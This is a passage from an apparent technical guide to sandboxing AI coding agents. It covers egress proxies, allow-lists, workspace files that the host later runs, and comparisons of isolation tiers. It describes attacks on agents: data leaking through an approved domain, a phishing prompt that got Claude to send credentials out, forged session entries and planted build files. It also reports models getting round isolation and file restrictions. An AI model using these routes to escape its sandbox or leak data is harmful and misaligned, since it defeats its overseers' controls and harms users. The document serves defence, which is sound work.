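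Code in the guest contacted only approved domains, so this was a failure only if Anthropic had also promised that workspace files could not reach an outsider. Users mostly care about whether outsiders can get their files, and Anthropic treated the leak as a flaw and fixed it.

A proxy inside the virtual machine fixes this by intercepting requests to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from those of other customers. This is close to Lampson's masking rule but covers only part of the channel, because the agent still determines the content sent to the account that the product has set.

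The proxy's location is a possible weakness, because hostile code that gained root in the guest might be able to disable it. Anthropic writes that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel and would survive such an attack. It doesn't describe the new proxy as one of the two. The repair still stops the reported attack, which didn't need root. For cloud sessions, Anthropic enforces the allow-list through a proxy outside the sandbox, which code inside can't reconfigure or bypass.

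### What an allow-list entry grants

Anthropic used to think of an egress allow-list as a filter on destinations. After the leak, it concluded that each entry is better understood as a grant of capability, because it gives access to every function the domain offers. Allowing `api.anthropic.com` had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

Before adding a domain to the allowlist, a team should work out what anyone with an account there can do and who can read the result. A developer might approve `github.com` so that the agent can download a library. The same entry lets hostile code publish a project or post a comment if it has an account key, which the attacker can supply. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as `github.com` can let data leak.

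Vendors' default lists tend to be broad. Docker includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services besides the AI ones, and advises users to remove entries they don't need. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset for Codex cloud tasks called "Common dependencies", which has about 70 domains, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. A preset saves a lot of trial and error, but a typical Python project needs only two of those domains to install its packages, and each of the others is one more domain that hostile code can contact.

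### Narrowing the grant

A proxy can check a request's method as well as its domain. OpenAI lets Codex users restrict cloud tasks to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve information. The proxy then refuses POST and the other methods that programs use to upload or change data. This limit is useful, but hostile code can still send out something as small as a key by putting it in the URL of a single GET request, although a large amount of data, such as a codebase, would take a great many requests.

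The limit also doesn't suit every service. It would have blocked the upload in the Cowork leak, but also Cowork's calls to the model, because both use POST.

| What the proxy checks | Effect on the Cowork leak | What hostile code can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | None | Use any function and any account at that domain |
| Domain and request method | Blocks the upload, but also calls to the model | Put small amounts of data in the addresses it requests |
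| Domain and session token | Blocks the upload | Do anything the session's own token allows |

Another approach is to grant access only when the job needs it. In Codex's cloud service, setup scripts install packages with full internet access, and the agent then works offline by default. Before the agent starts, OpenAI removes any secrets the user configured for setup. This protects well against planted text, because the agent reads the project only after access to the network and the secrets has been removed. It protects much less against a malicious package, whose installation script runs while both are available.

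A product can also give an agent indexed search results instead of live web access. Codex's web search does this by default, using an index that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI says it does this to reduce exposure to prompt injection, but it still advises treating the results as untrusted. A search in this mode also sends no request to a website that an attacker controls. If the user gives Codex full access to the machine, search switches to live results.

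All these rules depend on the proxy correctly identifying a connection's actual destination. Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox may get around this with domain fronting, in which a program names an approved host outside the encrypted part of a connection and a different host inside it. This can work when the same hosting company serves both hosts. A proxy that decrypts traffic, as a credential proxy does, can compare the two names. A proxy also needs to decrypt traffic to check methods or tokens.

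An approved domain name can also lead to the wrong machine, because whoever controls the domain can point it at a private address, such as that of a server inside the user's company. Codex's optional network proxy therefore looks up each name and blocks those that lead to private addresses. OpenAI describes the check as best effort, because the address can change between the check and the connection, and recommends additional controls at a lower level "if hostile DNS is in scope".

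Codex has separate settings for turning network access on and for restricting it. If a developer turns on access without enabling the network proxy, commands get unrestricted access, even if the configuration lists approved domains. Before relying on the list, a developer can check whether it is enforced by trying to contact an unlisted domain.

Designers now have to plan for models, as well as outsiders, testing these limits. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

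### When the user delivers the attack

In the February 2026 phishing exercise at Anthropic, Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials from their home folder to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. In the Cowork leak, the stolen file was in the project and went to an approved service.

Either a network rule or a file boundary would have stopped the phishing prompt, but if the prompt had sent the data through an approved service, only the file boundary would have helped. Neither would have stopped the Cowork leak, because the files were in the workspace and the domain was on the allowlist.

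Twenty-five runs of a single prompt are weak evidence of how often other prompts would work. But Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, so the weakness isn't unique to models.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a canary string, distinctive text that would reveal whether any agent had read the thread. Teams that collect examples of prompt injection should probably store them where their own agents can't read them.

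### Files that take effect on the host

Suppose the agent in the developer's micro-VM works directly on the project folder, which the host shares with the guest. Hostile code in the guest adds a line to the project's `Makefile`, a file of build instructions. When the developer later runs `make` on the host, the new line runs with the developer's full rights. The guest did nothing forbidden, because it had permission to change that file.

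Lampson's transitivity rule covers this case because he defined a call as any transfer of control that the confined program causes, and the developer's build is in effect a delayed call. The developer trusts `make` because it isn't malicious, but `make` runs whatever commands its input file contains, so it isn't trustworthy in Lampson's sense unless the developer also controls that file.

Docker lists the kinds of workspace file that need attention:

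| File or folder | What acts on it | When |
|---|---|---|
| `.git/hooks/` | Git | At a commit, a push or another Git action |
| `.github/workflows/`, `.gitlab-ci.yml` | The project's automated jobs | After a push |
| `Makefile`, `package.json`, `Cargo.toml` | Build tools and package managers | During a build or installation |
| `.vscode/tasks.json`, `.idea/` | The code editor | Possibly as soon as the developer opens the project |
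| `.claude/settings.json`, `.codex/config.toml` | A coding agent on the host | When the agent starts or reaches an event that has a hook |

Git hooks are the easiest to miss, because `git diff`, the usual command for reviewing changes, doesn't show them. Changes to automated jobs can do the most damage, because those jobs often run on another machine with credentials for publishing the software. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Pillar Security had used similar files to get past the boundaries of four popular products.

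An agent's own records can have the same effect. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a forged entry to a saved session in each of three terminal coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When they resumed the sessions, all three agents loaded the entry as a message from the user. Anthropic expects similar problems with memory files and standing instructions such as `CLAUDE.md`, which an agent reloads every time it starts. Lampson's rules require a confined program to keep no memory between calls. Few users would accept that in an agent, so saved sessions and memory files need protection like any other file that can direct later actions.

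A process in one of Docker's local sandboxes can write text to the host's clipboard, though it can't read text already there. Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting anything on the host.

### Settings that arrive with a project

A project's files can also be dangerous. Before Anthropic made Claude Code wait for consent, a developer could trigger a malicious hook in a project's settings just by opening the project, for example to review a stranger's proposed change.

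Anthropic advises other builders to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same machine like requests from the internet. A stranger may have written the input, even though these actions feel local and therefore safe. Similarly, Codex ignores a project's configuration files, hooks and rules unless the user has trusted the project, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

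Accepting the prompt can grant more than a user expects. Anthropic explains that Claude Code merges the lists of writable folders from all its settings files, so a project can add folders where sandboxed commands may write. A project's settings can therefore loosen the boundary meant to contain its code. Someone who only wants to read a stranger's code is safer declining the prompt or opening the project in a disposable virtual machine.

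Consent can also go out of date. A developer may trust a folder today and download a new version of its settings tomorrow. Builders have to decide whether the earlier consent covers the new version, and asking again whenever hooks or permissions change seems safer. The problem is worse with hosted MCP servers, because their operators can change what a tool does after the user has approved it, and the user has no new file to inspect.

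### Ways to share a project

Products offer several ways to limit what shared files can do, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mount | Changes to the host's files | Reading, and so leaks over the network |
| Private clone | Changes to the host's copy before the user merges them | Reading the original, and harmful changes that the user merges |
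| No-delete mount | Deletion of files | Harmful edits and overwriting |
| Resolving links before checking a path | Use of a link to reach files outside the workspace | Hard links |
| Protected paths | Changes to particular dangerous files | Files that are not on the list |
| Review before running | Any harmful change that the reviewer recognises | Changes that the reviewer misses |

**Read-only mounts** suit reference material that the agent needs to read but not change, but they don't keep anything secret. In its guidance on folder access for Claude Desktop, Anthropic tells administrators not to put the home folder on the list of folders that users may share, even as read-only, because Claude can read every folder on the list and the home folder contains login keys. The effect of a read-only setting can also vary within a product. In Claude Desktop, it stops Claude from changing the folder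 in Cowork sessions but not in coding sessions.

**Private clones** let the agent edit freely without touching the original. In Docker's clone mode, the host's repository appears in the virtual machine as a read-only folder, and the agent works on its own copy. The developer then fetches the changes with Git, and nothing enters their files until they merge the changes or check them out. Hostile code can't plant a Git hook this way, because the agent never writes to the host's `.git` folder and Git doesn't transfer hooks when it fetches, but a merge can still bring in a changed `Makefile`.

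Docker emphasises that clone mode stops the agent from changing the original files but not from reading them. The read-only folder includes files that Git normally ignores, such as a `.env` file containing passwords. Docker also states that the settings in the repository's `.git/config` stay on the host. The agent's copy has its own settings, but the original file is inside the read-only folder, so the agent can presumably read an access token stored there. A developer can avoid this by creating a sandbox with no shared folder and giving it only the files the job requires.

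Claude Cowork has three mount modes, which are read-only, read-write and **no-delete**. The no-delete mode guards against a common accident, in which an agent tidying a folder removes something the user wanted. It is a weak defence against hostile code, which can still ruin a document by overwriting it. A backup that the agent can't reach protects against both.

**Resolving links** matters wherever software compares a requested path with a list of approved folders. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location. Suppose the workspace is `/home/dev/project` and contains a link named `notes` that points to `/home/dev/.ssh`, where login keys are stored. Software that compares only the text of the path approves `/home/dev/project/notes`, because it starts with the right folder. If the software follows the link first, it compares `/home/dev/.ssh` with the list and refuses access.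 Anthropic resolves links before checking which folders users may attach, and Docker's sandboxes don't follow symbolic links that lead outside the workspace.

A hard link defeats this check because it is a second name for the same file, not a pointer to it. Docker warns that an agent can read and change a file outside a directly mounted workspace if the workspace contains a hard link to it. Code in the guest can't create a hard link to a file it can't see, so the exposure comes from links that already exist. Some package managers, such as pnpm, routinely create hard links to save disk space, so an edit in one project could alter a library that other projects use. Clone mode prevents writes through such links.

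**Protected paths** keep particular files and folders read-only inside a writable workspace. Codex protects `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` this way, and if `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, it protects that folder too. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes to Git hooks, shell startup files and the project's list of MCP servers. By default, it also blocks writes to Git's configuration file, which can name commands for Git to run.

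These rules have to apply to every process. Li and colleagues found that the agents they tested often checked access in individual tools, so a write that the file tool refused could still go through the shell. The operating system can prevent this by enforcing the rules on every command an agent starts. However, it can't supply a complete list of dangerous files. Neither vendor's list includes ordinary build files, since agents often need to edit them. OpenAI says its protection for `.codex` and `.agents` applies where those folders exist, so a team should test whether a command can create a missing one.

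**Review** has to catch whatever the other remedies let through. Docker recommends treating files from a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor, which means reading the changes before running anything that depends on them. With a direct mount, the changes are already in the developer's folder, and because some editors can run a project's tasks on opening it, inspecting the changes there could run the code. Viewing them as plain text first avoids this, but the developer has to check the hooks folder separately.

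Reviewers get tired, as do people who approve commands one at a time. Reviewing the finished changes once is still more manageable than judging a hundred commands out of context, and private clones help by collecting all the changes in one place. A team can reduce the work further by running builds and tests inside the boundary, so that a harmful change the reviewer misses does its damage there first. Before the code runs on the host, the reviewer can then concentrate on the files that other programs execute automatically.

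## Choosing a tier for a given job

A stronger tier is worth using only if it stops an attack in the team's threat model. A micro-VM may be safe from a kernel flaw that exposes every container on the same server, but it is no better than a container at stopping an attack that works by planting a build file.

### Eight attacks against four arrangements

The table assumes that hostile code is already running as one of the agent's shell commands, and that the agent can write to a workspace it shares with the host. "Stopped" means the usual setup stops the attack. "If configured" means somebody must add a setting or another control to stop it. The container is an ordinary one that shares the host's kernel, and no two customers share a container or a micro-VM.

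| Attack | Unrestricted process | Restricted process | Container | Micro-VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a key file in the home folder | Not stopped: the code has the user's rights | If configured: the usual policy allows broad reading | Stopped: the file isn't in the image | Stopped: the file isn't in the guest |
| Deleting the workspace | Not stopped: the code has the user's rights | If configured: the agent works on a copy | If configured: the agent works on a copy | If configured: the agent works on a copy |
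| Sending data to an allowed domain | Not stopped: every domain is open | Not stopped: the policy permits the connection | Not stopped: the policy permits the connection | Not stopped: the policy permits the connection |
| Planting a file that the host will run | Not stopped: the code can write anywhere the user can | If configured: protected paths, or a copy that someone reviews | If configured: protected paths, or a copy that someone reviews | If configured: a copy that someone reviews |
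| Exploiting a kernel flaw | Not stopped: the host's kernel answers the code | Not stopped, unless a filter happens to block the call the attack needs | If configured: a substitute kernel such as gVisor | Stopped: the flaw is in the guest's kernel, though flaws in KVM remain |
| Exploiting a flaw in the virtual machine monitor | Doesn't arise: there is no monitor | Doesn't arise: there is no monitor | Doesn't arise: there is no monitor | If configured: a jailer confines the monitor |
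| Reaching another customer's data | Not stopped: all the code runs under one account | If configured: separate accounts and folders | Stopped, barring a flaw in the kernel or container runtime | Stopped, barring a flaw in the monitor or KVM |
| Using up resources | Not stopped: few limits apply | If configured: limits on memory and processes | If configured: Docker sets no memory limit by default | If configured: memory is fixed, but disk, network and logs need limits |

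The entries for deleting the workspace, sending data to an allowed domain and planting a file are almost the same in all three isolated columns. In each case, the hostile code uses access that the agent needs for its job. A proxy can narrow what is allowed, as Anthropic's does by checking the session token, but a team can put such a proxy in front of any tier.

The resources row changes only slightly. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent ran a command that prints the same line forever. The platform saved the output for users to fetch later, and the saved text grew to tens of gigabytes, which a limit on the sandbox's memory would not have prevented.

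Containers rely on programs such as runc and containerd, which have had serious flaws, so the kind of risk in the monitor row is not unique to micro-VMs.

Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) reports a test of two kinds of attack, with the same coding agent run in three setups: a micro-VM with no network filter, an ordinary container under NVIDIA's OpenShell (which adds Landlock, seccomp and a strict list of network destinations), and a combination of the two. The first attack sent the agent's environment variables to an outside server. The second used the Copy Fail kernel flaw to alter a harmless marker file that other containers could see.

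| Setup | Data theft | Kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-VM alone | Succeeded | Failed |
| OpenShell alone | Failed | Succeeded |
| Both together | Failed | Failed |

Red Hat sells the micro-VM product and chose one attack to suit each defence, so the clear-cut result is to be expected. The test is still useful because it shows a restricted process failing against a real kernel flaw with all its protections switched on. The stolen data was going to a server that wasn't on the approved list. If the attacker had used an approved server, the combined setup would have let the data through too.

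### How long a start takes

Several of the available measurements come from people with a product to promote. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) timed their own Linux process sandbox, which uses Landlock and seccomp, against Docker on a modest laptop-class machine. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which develops Sandlock as open source. In *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, Huici cites a 2017 research paper by a team at what became Unikraft, the micro-VM hosting company he now runs. The figures for software that loads large libraries come from Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, a mostly academic project to make sandboxes start faster.

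| Environment | Time to start | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | About 6 ms | Wang and Zheng |
| Docker container on the same machine | About 260 ms (44 times as long) | Wang and Zheng |
| Minimal virtual machine, 2017 | About 4 ms | The team cited by Huici |
| Docker container, 2017 | About 150 ms | The team cited by Huici |
| Firecracker with a minimal guest, 2020 | Under 125 ms | Agache and colleagues |
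| Container restored from a snapshot with a large library loaded | 0.29–0.42 s | Sivaraman and colleagues |
| Container whose image is not yet on the host | 17.4 s | Sivaraman and colleagues |

In the 2017 comparison, virtual machines started faster than containers, contrary to the usual assumption, but the guest did almost nothing. Wang and Zheng also list times for Firecracker, gVisor and bubblewrap, which they did not benchmark themselves.

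The tier has little to do with the slowest case, in which downloading and unpacking the layer that held three Python libraries took 15.0 of the 17.4 seconds. A team trying to cut milliseconds from a micro-VM's boot time may be working on the wrong problem.

Snapshots avoid most of that delay, but a snapshot that holds every library anyone might want is slow to load. Sivaraman and colleagues restored 50 snapshots of different sizes and fitted a line to the results:

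```
restore time in seconds = 0.32 + 0.0031 × snapshot size in megabytes
```

By this formula, a 100 MB snapshot takes about 0.6 seconds and a 1,000 MB one about 3.4. Predicting what to include in a snapshot is also hard. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions they studied, the agent imported new packages after its first step. They therefore build a small set of snapshots and, for each request, pick the one with the lowest expected total time to restore it and load anything missing.

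### One machine per call or one per session

Suppose an agent platform handles 10,000 tool calls a day and a machine takes 150 milliseconds to start. It can give every call a fresh machine, or let the calls of one session share. With 50 calls to a session, the sums are:

```
one machine per call:     10,000 × 0.15 s        = 1,500 s = 25 minutes a day
one machine per session:  (10,000 ÷ 50) × 0.15 s = 30 s a day
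```

Twenty-five minutes of machine time costs very little. The delay to each call matters more, but it is small compared with the model's response time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, gives that response time as 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so a 150-millisecond start adds between 5% and 30%. If each start took 17.4 seconds, the same 10,000 calls would need about 48 hours of machine time with a new machine for every call, or 58 minutes with one for every session. A new machine for every call is therefore practical if its software is ready in advance.

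A coding agent's calls still usually share one environment, because each call depends on the ones before it. If the agent installs a package in one call, the package has to be available to `pytest` in the next.

The drawback is that hostile code from one call can affect every later call in the session. It can leave a process running in the background, replace a program that the agent will use again, or wait for a later step to bring in a credential. If the third call of 50 runs a malicious package, the remaining 47 run on a machine the attacker may control. The team also can no longer give each call only the access it needs.

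DeepSeek's platform runs short, independent jobs, such as small scripts, in existing containers, with best-effort cleanup after each one. This is a riskier kind of sharing, and Huang and colleagues give it their lowest rating for isolation. DeepSeek's agents searched logs and internal communication channels for answers that earlier work might have left behind, so leftover data is a real risk. Reusing containers is reasonable for jobs that belong to the same owner and handle nothing secret, but it is a bad idea between customers.

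A sensible compromise is to share one machine within a session, start a new one for the next task, and give a separate machine to any call that runs unfamiliar code and doesn't need the session's state.

### Memory and speed while running

A virtual machine that lasts for a whole session occupies memory even while it waits for the model's next tool call. On DeepSeek's platform, the median micro-VM lived for 15.5 minutes, and about 90% of sandboxes used at most 5% of the processor time they had requested. Many sandboxes can therefore share a processor, and memory limits how many can run at once.

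Huang and colleagues report stable operation with 3,200 containers or 800 micro-VMs on one server. Their servers average about 1.6 terabytes of memory, or roughly half a gigabyte per container and two gigabytes per micro-VM. The fourfold difference doesn't reflect virtualization overhead alone, because the two kinds of sandbox did different work and neither number was a hard limit.

Some of the extra memory holds duplicates, since the host and each guest may keep their own copy of the same file. DeepSeek let micro-VMs share one copy of read-only files, which cut peak memory use by 40.2% in a test but raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%. AWS avoids sharing memory or files between guests because of side channels. A company hosting strangers' code would have more reason to follow AWS than DeepSeek does, since DeepSeek runs its own training jobs.

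Running speed depends heavily on the workload. Wang and Zheng found that Redis, a database that answers many small requests, ran at full speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of full speed in Docker. But when Sandlock has to check destinations, it adds about 35 microseconds to the round trip of a small request and reply between two programs running in Sandlock. Docker adds nothing measurable in the same test. Neither slowdown would be noticeable in an agent that mostly waits for a model.

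*Caging the Agents* reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each network connection and 20 to 40% overhead to sequential file reads. The healthcare agents it describes spend most of their time waiting for a model, so the slower reads hardly affect them. A coding agent that runs a large test suite would slow down more.

### What government agencies advise

Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on agents on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has a short section on isolation, which recommends that organisations divide their systems to limit a failing agent's blast radius, put high-risk agents in separate domains, and keep agents from writing to logs.

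That section does not mention processes, containers or virtual machines, so a team can't use it to justify one tier over another. It does help with other decisions, such as how to protect logs, since an agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did in any tier. The agencies also suggest sandboxing an agent early in a deployment and giving it more access as confidence grows.

Two of their general recommendations are much stricter. One is that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, which rules out the unrestricted process in the table. The other is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what companies already do with coding agents, and the advice doesn't cover how much isolation would make a sensitive task acceptable.

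### A developer's laptop

A restricted process is usually enough for a developer who watches the agent work on their own project on a laptop. It starts almost instantly and uses the tools already on the machine. The main assets to protect are the developer's login keys, their other files and their access to company servers, so the developer should block reading of the home folder, which the usual policy leaves open, and keep the list of allowed network destinations short. Kernel flaws remain a risk, but an acceptable one on a laptop that gets updates promptly, because a stolen key is much more likely.

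For Claude Code, Anthropic similarly suggests the per-command sandbox for everyday work, a wider boundary for unattended runs, and a dedicated virtual machine when a security policy requires a kernel separate from the host's.

The choice of tier depends as much on who is supervising the agent as on the machine it runs on. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork's office workers because the less a user can judge a command, the less the boundary should depend on that user's approval. This is a good rule, but it may lead a team to trust developers too much. Anthropic's own paid testers were doing coding work and still approved most of the dangerous commands. Attention therefore probably matters as much as expertise, and a developer who approves everything needs the same boundary as an office worker.

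A developer should move to a micro-VM when the agent will run unattended or work on a stranger's code. The extra start time is trivial for an hour-long session. The inconvenience is copying the project in and getting the changes back out safely.

A company also has to consider which tier it can enforce. According to Anthropic, the per-command sandbox is the only option that a company can enforce through Claude Code's own managed settings. A company can publish an approved container, but nothing in Claude Code makes developers use it, so the company needs separate device-management tools to prevent them from running the agent elsewhere. If half its developers would skip the stronger tier, a weaker one that everyone uses may protect the company better.

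### A hosted service with many customers

In a service that runs code for the public, the user may be the attacker, and the worst outcome is that one customer reads another's data. Restricted processes and ordinary containers are poor fits, because every customer would depend on the same kernel having no exploitable flaws. Even Wang and Zheng, who promote process sandboxes, write that for hostile code from many tenants "a microVM remains the right answer".

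A micro-VM for each customer's session is the natural default. gVisor, which claude.ai uses, is a reasonable alternative where the service needs to fit more sessions on each host and customers' programs are compatible with it. The provider should destroy the machine after the session, limit disk and network use as well as memory, and keep the machines that assign sessions out of reach of customers' code.

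A provider doesn't have to use one tier for everything. DeepSeek's platform offers four kinds of sandbox through one programming interface, and whoever submits the job picks the kind:

| Kind of sandbox | Typical jobs on DeepSeek's platform |
|---|---|
| Reused container | Short scripts and code compilation |
| Fresh container | Software engineering and general tool use |
| Firecracker micro-VM | Security tasks and computer use |
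| Full virtual machine | Android and programs that need graphics |

DeepSeek also runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so an attacker who escapes a container must still escape the virtual machine to reach the physical server. Containers in the same virtual machine remain exposed to one another. Giving each user separate virtual machines limits this exposure, though Huang and colleagues note that fewer sandboxes then fit on a server. For a commercial service, the added isolation seems worth the lost capacity.

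### An unattended agent with strong hacking skills

Some agents search for security flaws or attack test systems as part of their job. The model that writes the code running inside the boundary may be able to find new flaws in the boundary itself, and no person is there to notice.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that an agent can cause trouble without trying to escape. One agent searched every file on its system for some text, and reading one kernel file triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another was meant to send attack commands to a separate target machine but ran them in its own container, which also crashed the kernel. A third, looking for answers it wasn't supposed to see, tried to get around new file restrictions and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. Huang and colleagues say that their access controls are not a general defence against actions that trigger kernel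 bugs.

For this job, the sandbox should be a micro-VM with as few devices as possible and a jailer around the monitor. The team should also plan for the sandbox to fail, as OpenAI's network controls did in July 2026 and as did the off-the-shelf virtual machine that Trail of Bits reported on. The physical host should therefore hold nothing of value, which means no real credentials, no other customers and no route to the company's network. If the agent needs targets to attack, the team can place them on the same closed network. Logs should go to a machine the agent can't write to, and the team should rebuild the host after each run.

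A dedicated host costs more than another micro-VM on a shared server, but it offers protection that no tier in the table does. An agent that breaks out of the virtual machine finds nothing to steal and no other system it can reach.

The joint guidance likewise advises putting high-risk agents in separate domains. In later advice on using agents for cyber defence, the Australian agency again recommended isolating agents and strictly controlling their interactions with other systems, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Cyber defence often needs access to live systems, which the closed setup forbids. A team that needs both isolation and live access should run the search for flaws in isolation and have a person transfer the findings to the live environment.

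### The dispute over which tier fits agents

Wang and Zheng argue that containers and micro-VMs suit hosted services but are poorly suited to a developer's workstation, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute and the developer may not have administrator rights. Many attacks also use text to mislead the model, and stronger isolation of the code doesn't help against those. They prefer to give each step of a task different permissions. For example, a step that reads private files can run without network access, while a separate step uses the network without access to those files. Sandlock can also withdraw network access when the agent moves from installing packages to running tests.

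The Sandlock paper's argument depends on a threat model that excludes kernel flaws, side channels and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. All ten of the paper's own checks passed, which confirms that Sandlock's rules work in ordinary cases but is little evidence that they would stop a determined attacker.

Huici takes nearly the opposite view, that only virtual machines isolate and that "containers don't contain". The main evidence is the amount of code that must be free of serious flaws, which Huici estimates at about 250,000 lines for a virtual machine, 40 million for a container and 47 million for programs that share one language runtime. Huici also says that attackers were exploiting one of the November 2025 runc flaws by mid-2026.

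The comparison is right to favor micro-VMs, but it overstates their advantage. The 40 million lines are the whole Linux source tree, including drivers for hardware that a given server doesn't have. The 250,000 lines leave out the monitor and the rest of the host's kernel, which Firecracker also relies on. The line counts that Anjali and colleagues measured probably understate the advantage of micro-VMs, but they don't support a gap of 160 to 1.

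NanoVMs, another company that sells virtual machine software, is more sceptical. Its *The Shell is Not a Sandbox* (2026) argues that putting a program in Firecracker and calling it a sandbox is no safer than running it on a rented cloud server. This criticism is too harsh for the kernel row of the table, but fair for the rows on files and network access.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single boundary between inside and outside is too coarse, whichever tier enforces it. A sandbox applies its rules to files, connections and system calls. Planted text in a tool's reply breaks none of those rules, and neither does an agent that writes a file because of a false entry in its memory. The paper proposes labelling text by its origin when it enters, carrying the label through the agent's memory, and checking it again before each action. The diagnosis matches the rows that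 no tier changes. The remedy is much less certain, because the paper's stated contributions are a design, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, with no experiment.

Much of this dispute arises because each side assumes a different threat model. Huici is concerned with one tenant attacking another through the kernel, Wang and Zheng with what a permitted command can do on a laptop, and Zou and colleagues with what misleads the model. Their remedies also combine well. A micro-VM can have a proxy that checks each request, and Red Hat's test shows that a process sandbox works inside a micro-VM.

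The main disagreement is whether an ordinary developer should treat kernel flaws as in scope. According to Red Hat, CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of exploited flaws in May 2026, so attacks on kernel flaws are no longer theoretical. For code from strangers, that makes a micro-VM the better choice. For an attended agent working on the developer's own project, Wang and Zheng have the better case, as long as the developer installs kernel updates.

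### A different tier for each tool

An agent's tools differ in how much damage they could do, so a team can choose a tier for each one. A tool that formats source code can run as a restricted process with no network access. An installer that runs strangers' scripts can go in a micro-VM. A web fetcher can have network access but no project files. Wang and Zheng suggest that an MCP server could start each tool call as a separate process under its own rules, which would need no change to the agent loop.

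In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and put the model server, the chat server and each agent's capabilities in sandboxes too. An attacker who takes over one capability then doesn't automatically control the others, but someone has to configure every connection between the sandboxes.

Shared files can undo the separation between tiers. If an installer in a micro-VM plants a script in the workspace and the formatter later runs it on the host, the hostile code reaches the weaker tier without having to break out of the micro-VM. Tools in different tiers should have separate folders, or the team should treat them all as being in the weakest tier that runs the shared files.

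The approach also depends on knowing what each tool does. A tool's maker normally writes its description, so an attacker can describe a tool however they like. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers may publish tools under names similar to those of legitimate tools. They recommend an approved list of tools and versions, with descriptions in a standard format that avoids persuasive language.

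A list of approved tools is harder to maintain when web pages supply the tools. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a page offer tools to an agent in the browser. A page's own code and the advertising scripts it loads can both register tools, and the proposal sets no boundary between them. A tool can be described as read-only and still send the data it reads elsewhere.

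The defence gives each tool a colour. Green tools have a verified origin and have behaved as declared, so the agent may use them directly. Yellow tools have a verified origin but declare that they change something, so they get a further check. Red tools have no valid origin or have broken their declaration, and the system quarantines or blocks them. The browser monitors each tool as it runs and changes its colour to red if, for example, a tool declared read-only contacts a server.

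A separate model that cannot call tools reads the suspicious descriptions and results first. In tests, it stopped all 80 attacks hidden in tool descriptions and 78 of 80 hidden in tool results. In the two failures, a malicious tool's name was enough to make the agent call it before the check had finished. Lee and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows the system can get past the description check by putting instructions in tool names, and they recommend delaying every call until the checks are complete.

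The labels have two other weaknesses. Any script on the page gets a valid credential when it registers a tool, so the origin check can't distinguish the site's own tools from those of a compromised advertisement. A label that changes only after a tool misbehaves can't protect data that has already left.

A safer rule is to let labels add restrictions but never remove them. A new tool starts in the strictest tier, whatever its maker says about it, and moves to a looser one only after someone on the team has examined what it can do. If a tool claims to be read-only, the team can run it with read-only files and no network access. The tool will work normally if the claim is true, and any attempt to write files or reach the network will fail.

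## Checking that the boundary holds

A broken sandbox usually looks the same as a working one, because an agent doing ordinary tasks seldom tries anything forbidden. The team therefore has to attempt harmless versions of the forbidden actions and compare the results with the guarantees in its threat model.

### Testing each promise

Take the promise that code in the sandbox cannot read files outside the workspace. The test has six steps:

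1. Create a marker file in the home folder that contains a random phrase. A real key would be a poor marker, because if the test fails, the key goes to the model provider with the rest of the command's output.
2. Read the file from an ordinary terminal. This has to work, or a later failure could have another cause, such as a mistyped path.
3. Start the agent with the version, settings and permission mode it will use for real work, and ask it to run the same command.
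4. Check that the command ran and failed. If the model declined to run it, the result shows nothing about the boundary.
5. On the host, search the session record for the phrase and look for a log entry about the refusal.
6. Ask the agent to do something permitted, such as reading a file in the workspace. A sandbox so broken that every command fails would pass all the other tests.

Anthropic suggests a similar check for Claude Code, in which Claude tries to create a file called `~/sandbox-probe`. The user has to ask Claude to run the command, because commands typed at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox. If Claude offers to retry outside the sandbox, the user should decline. A network test in an ordinary session doesn't cover an overnight run that skips permission prompts, because skipping them can also loosen the network limits.

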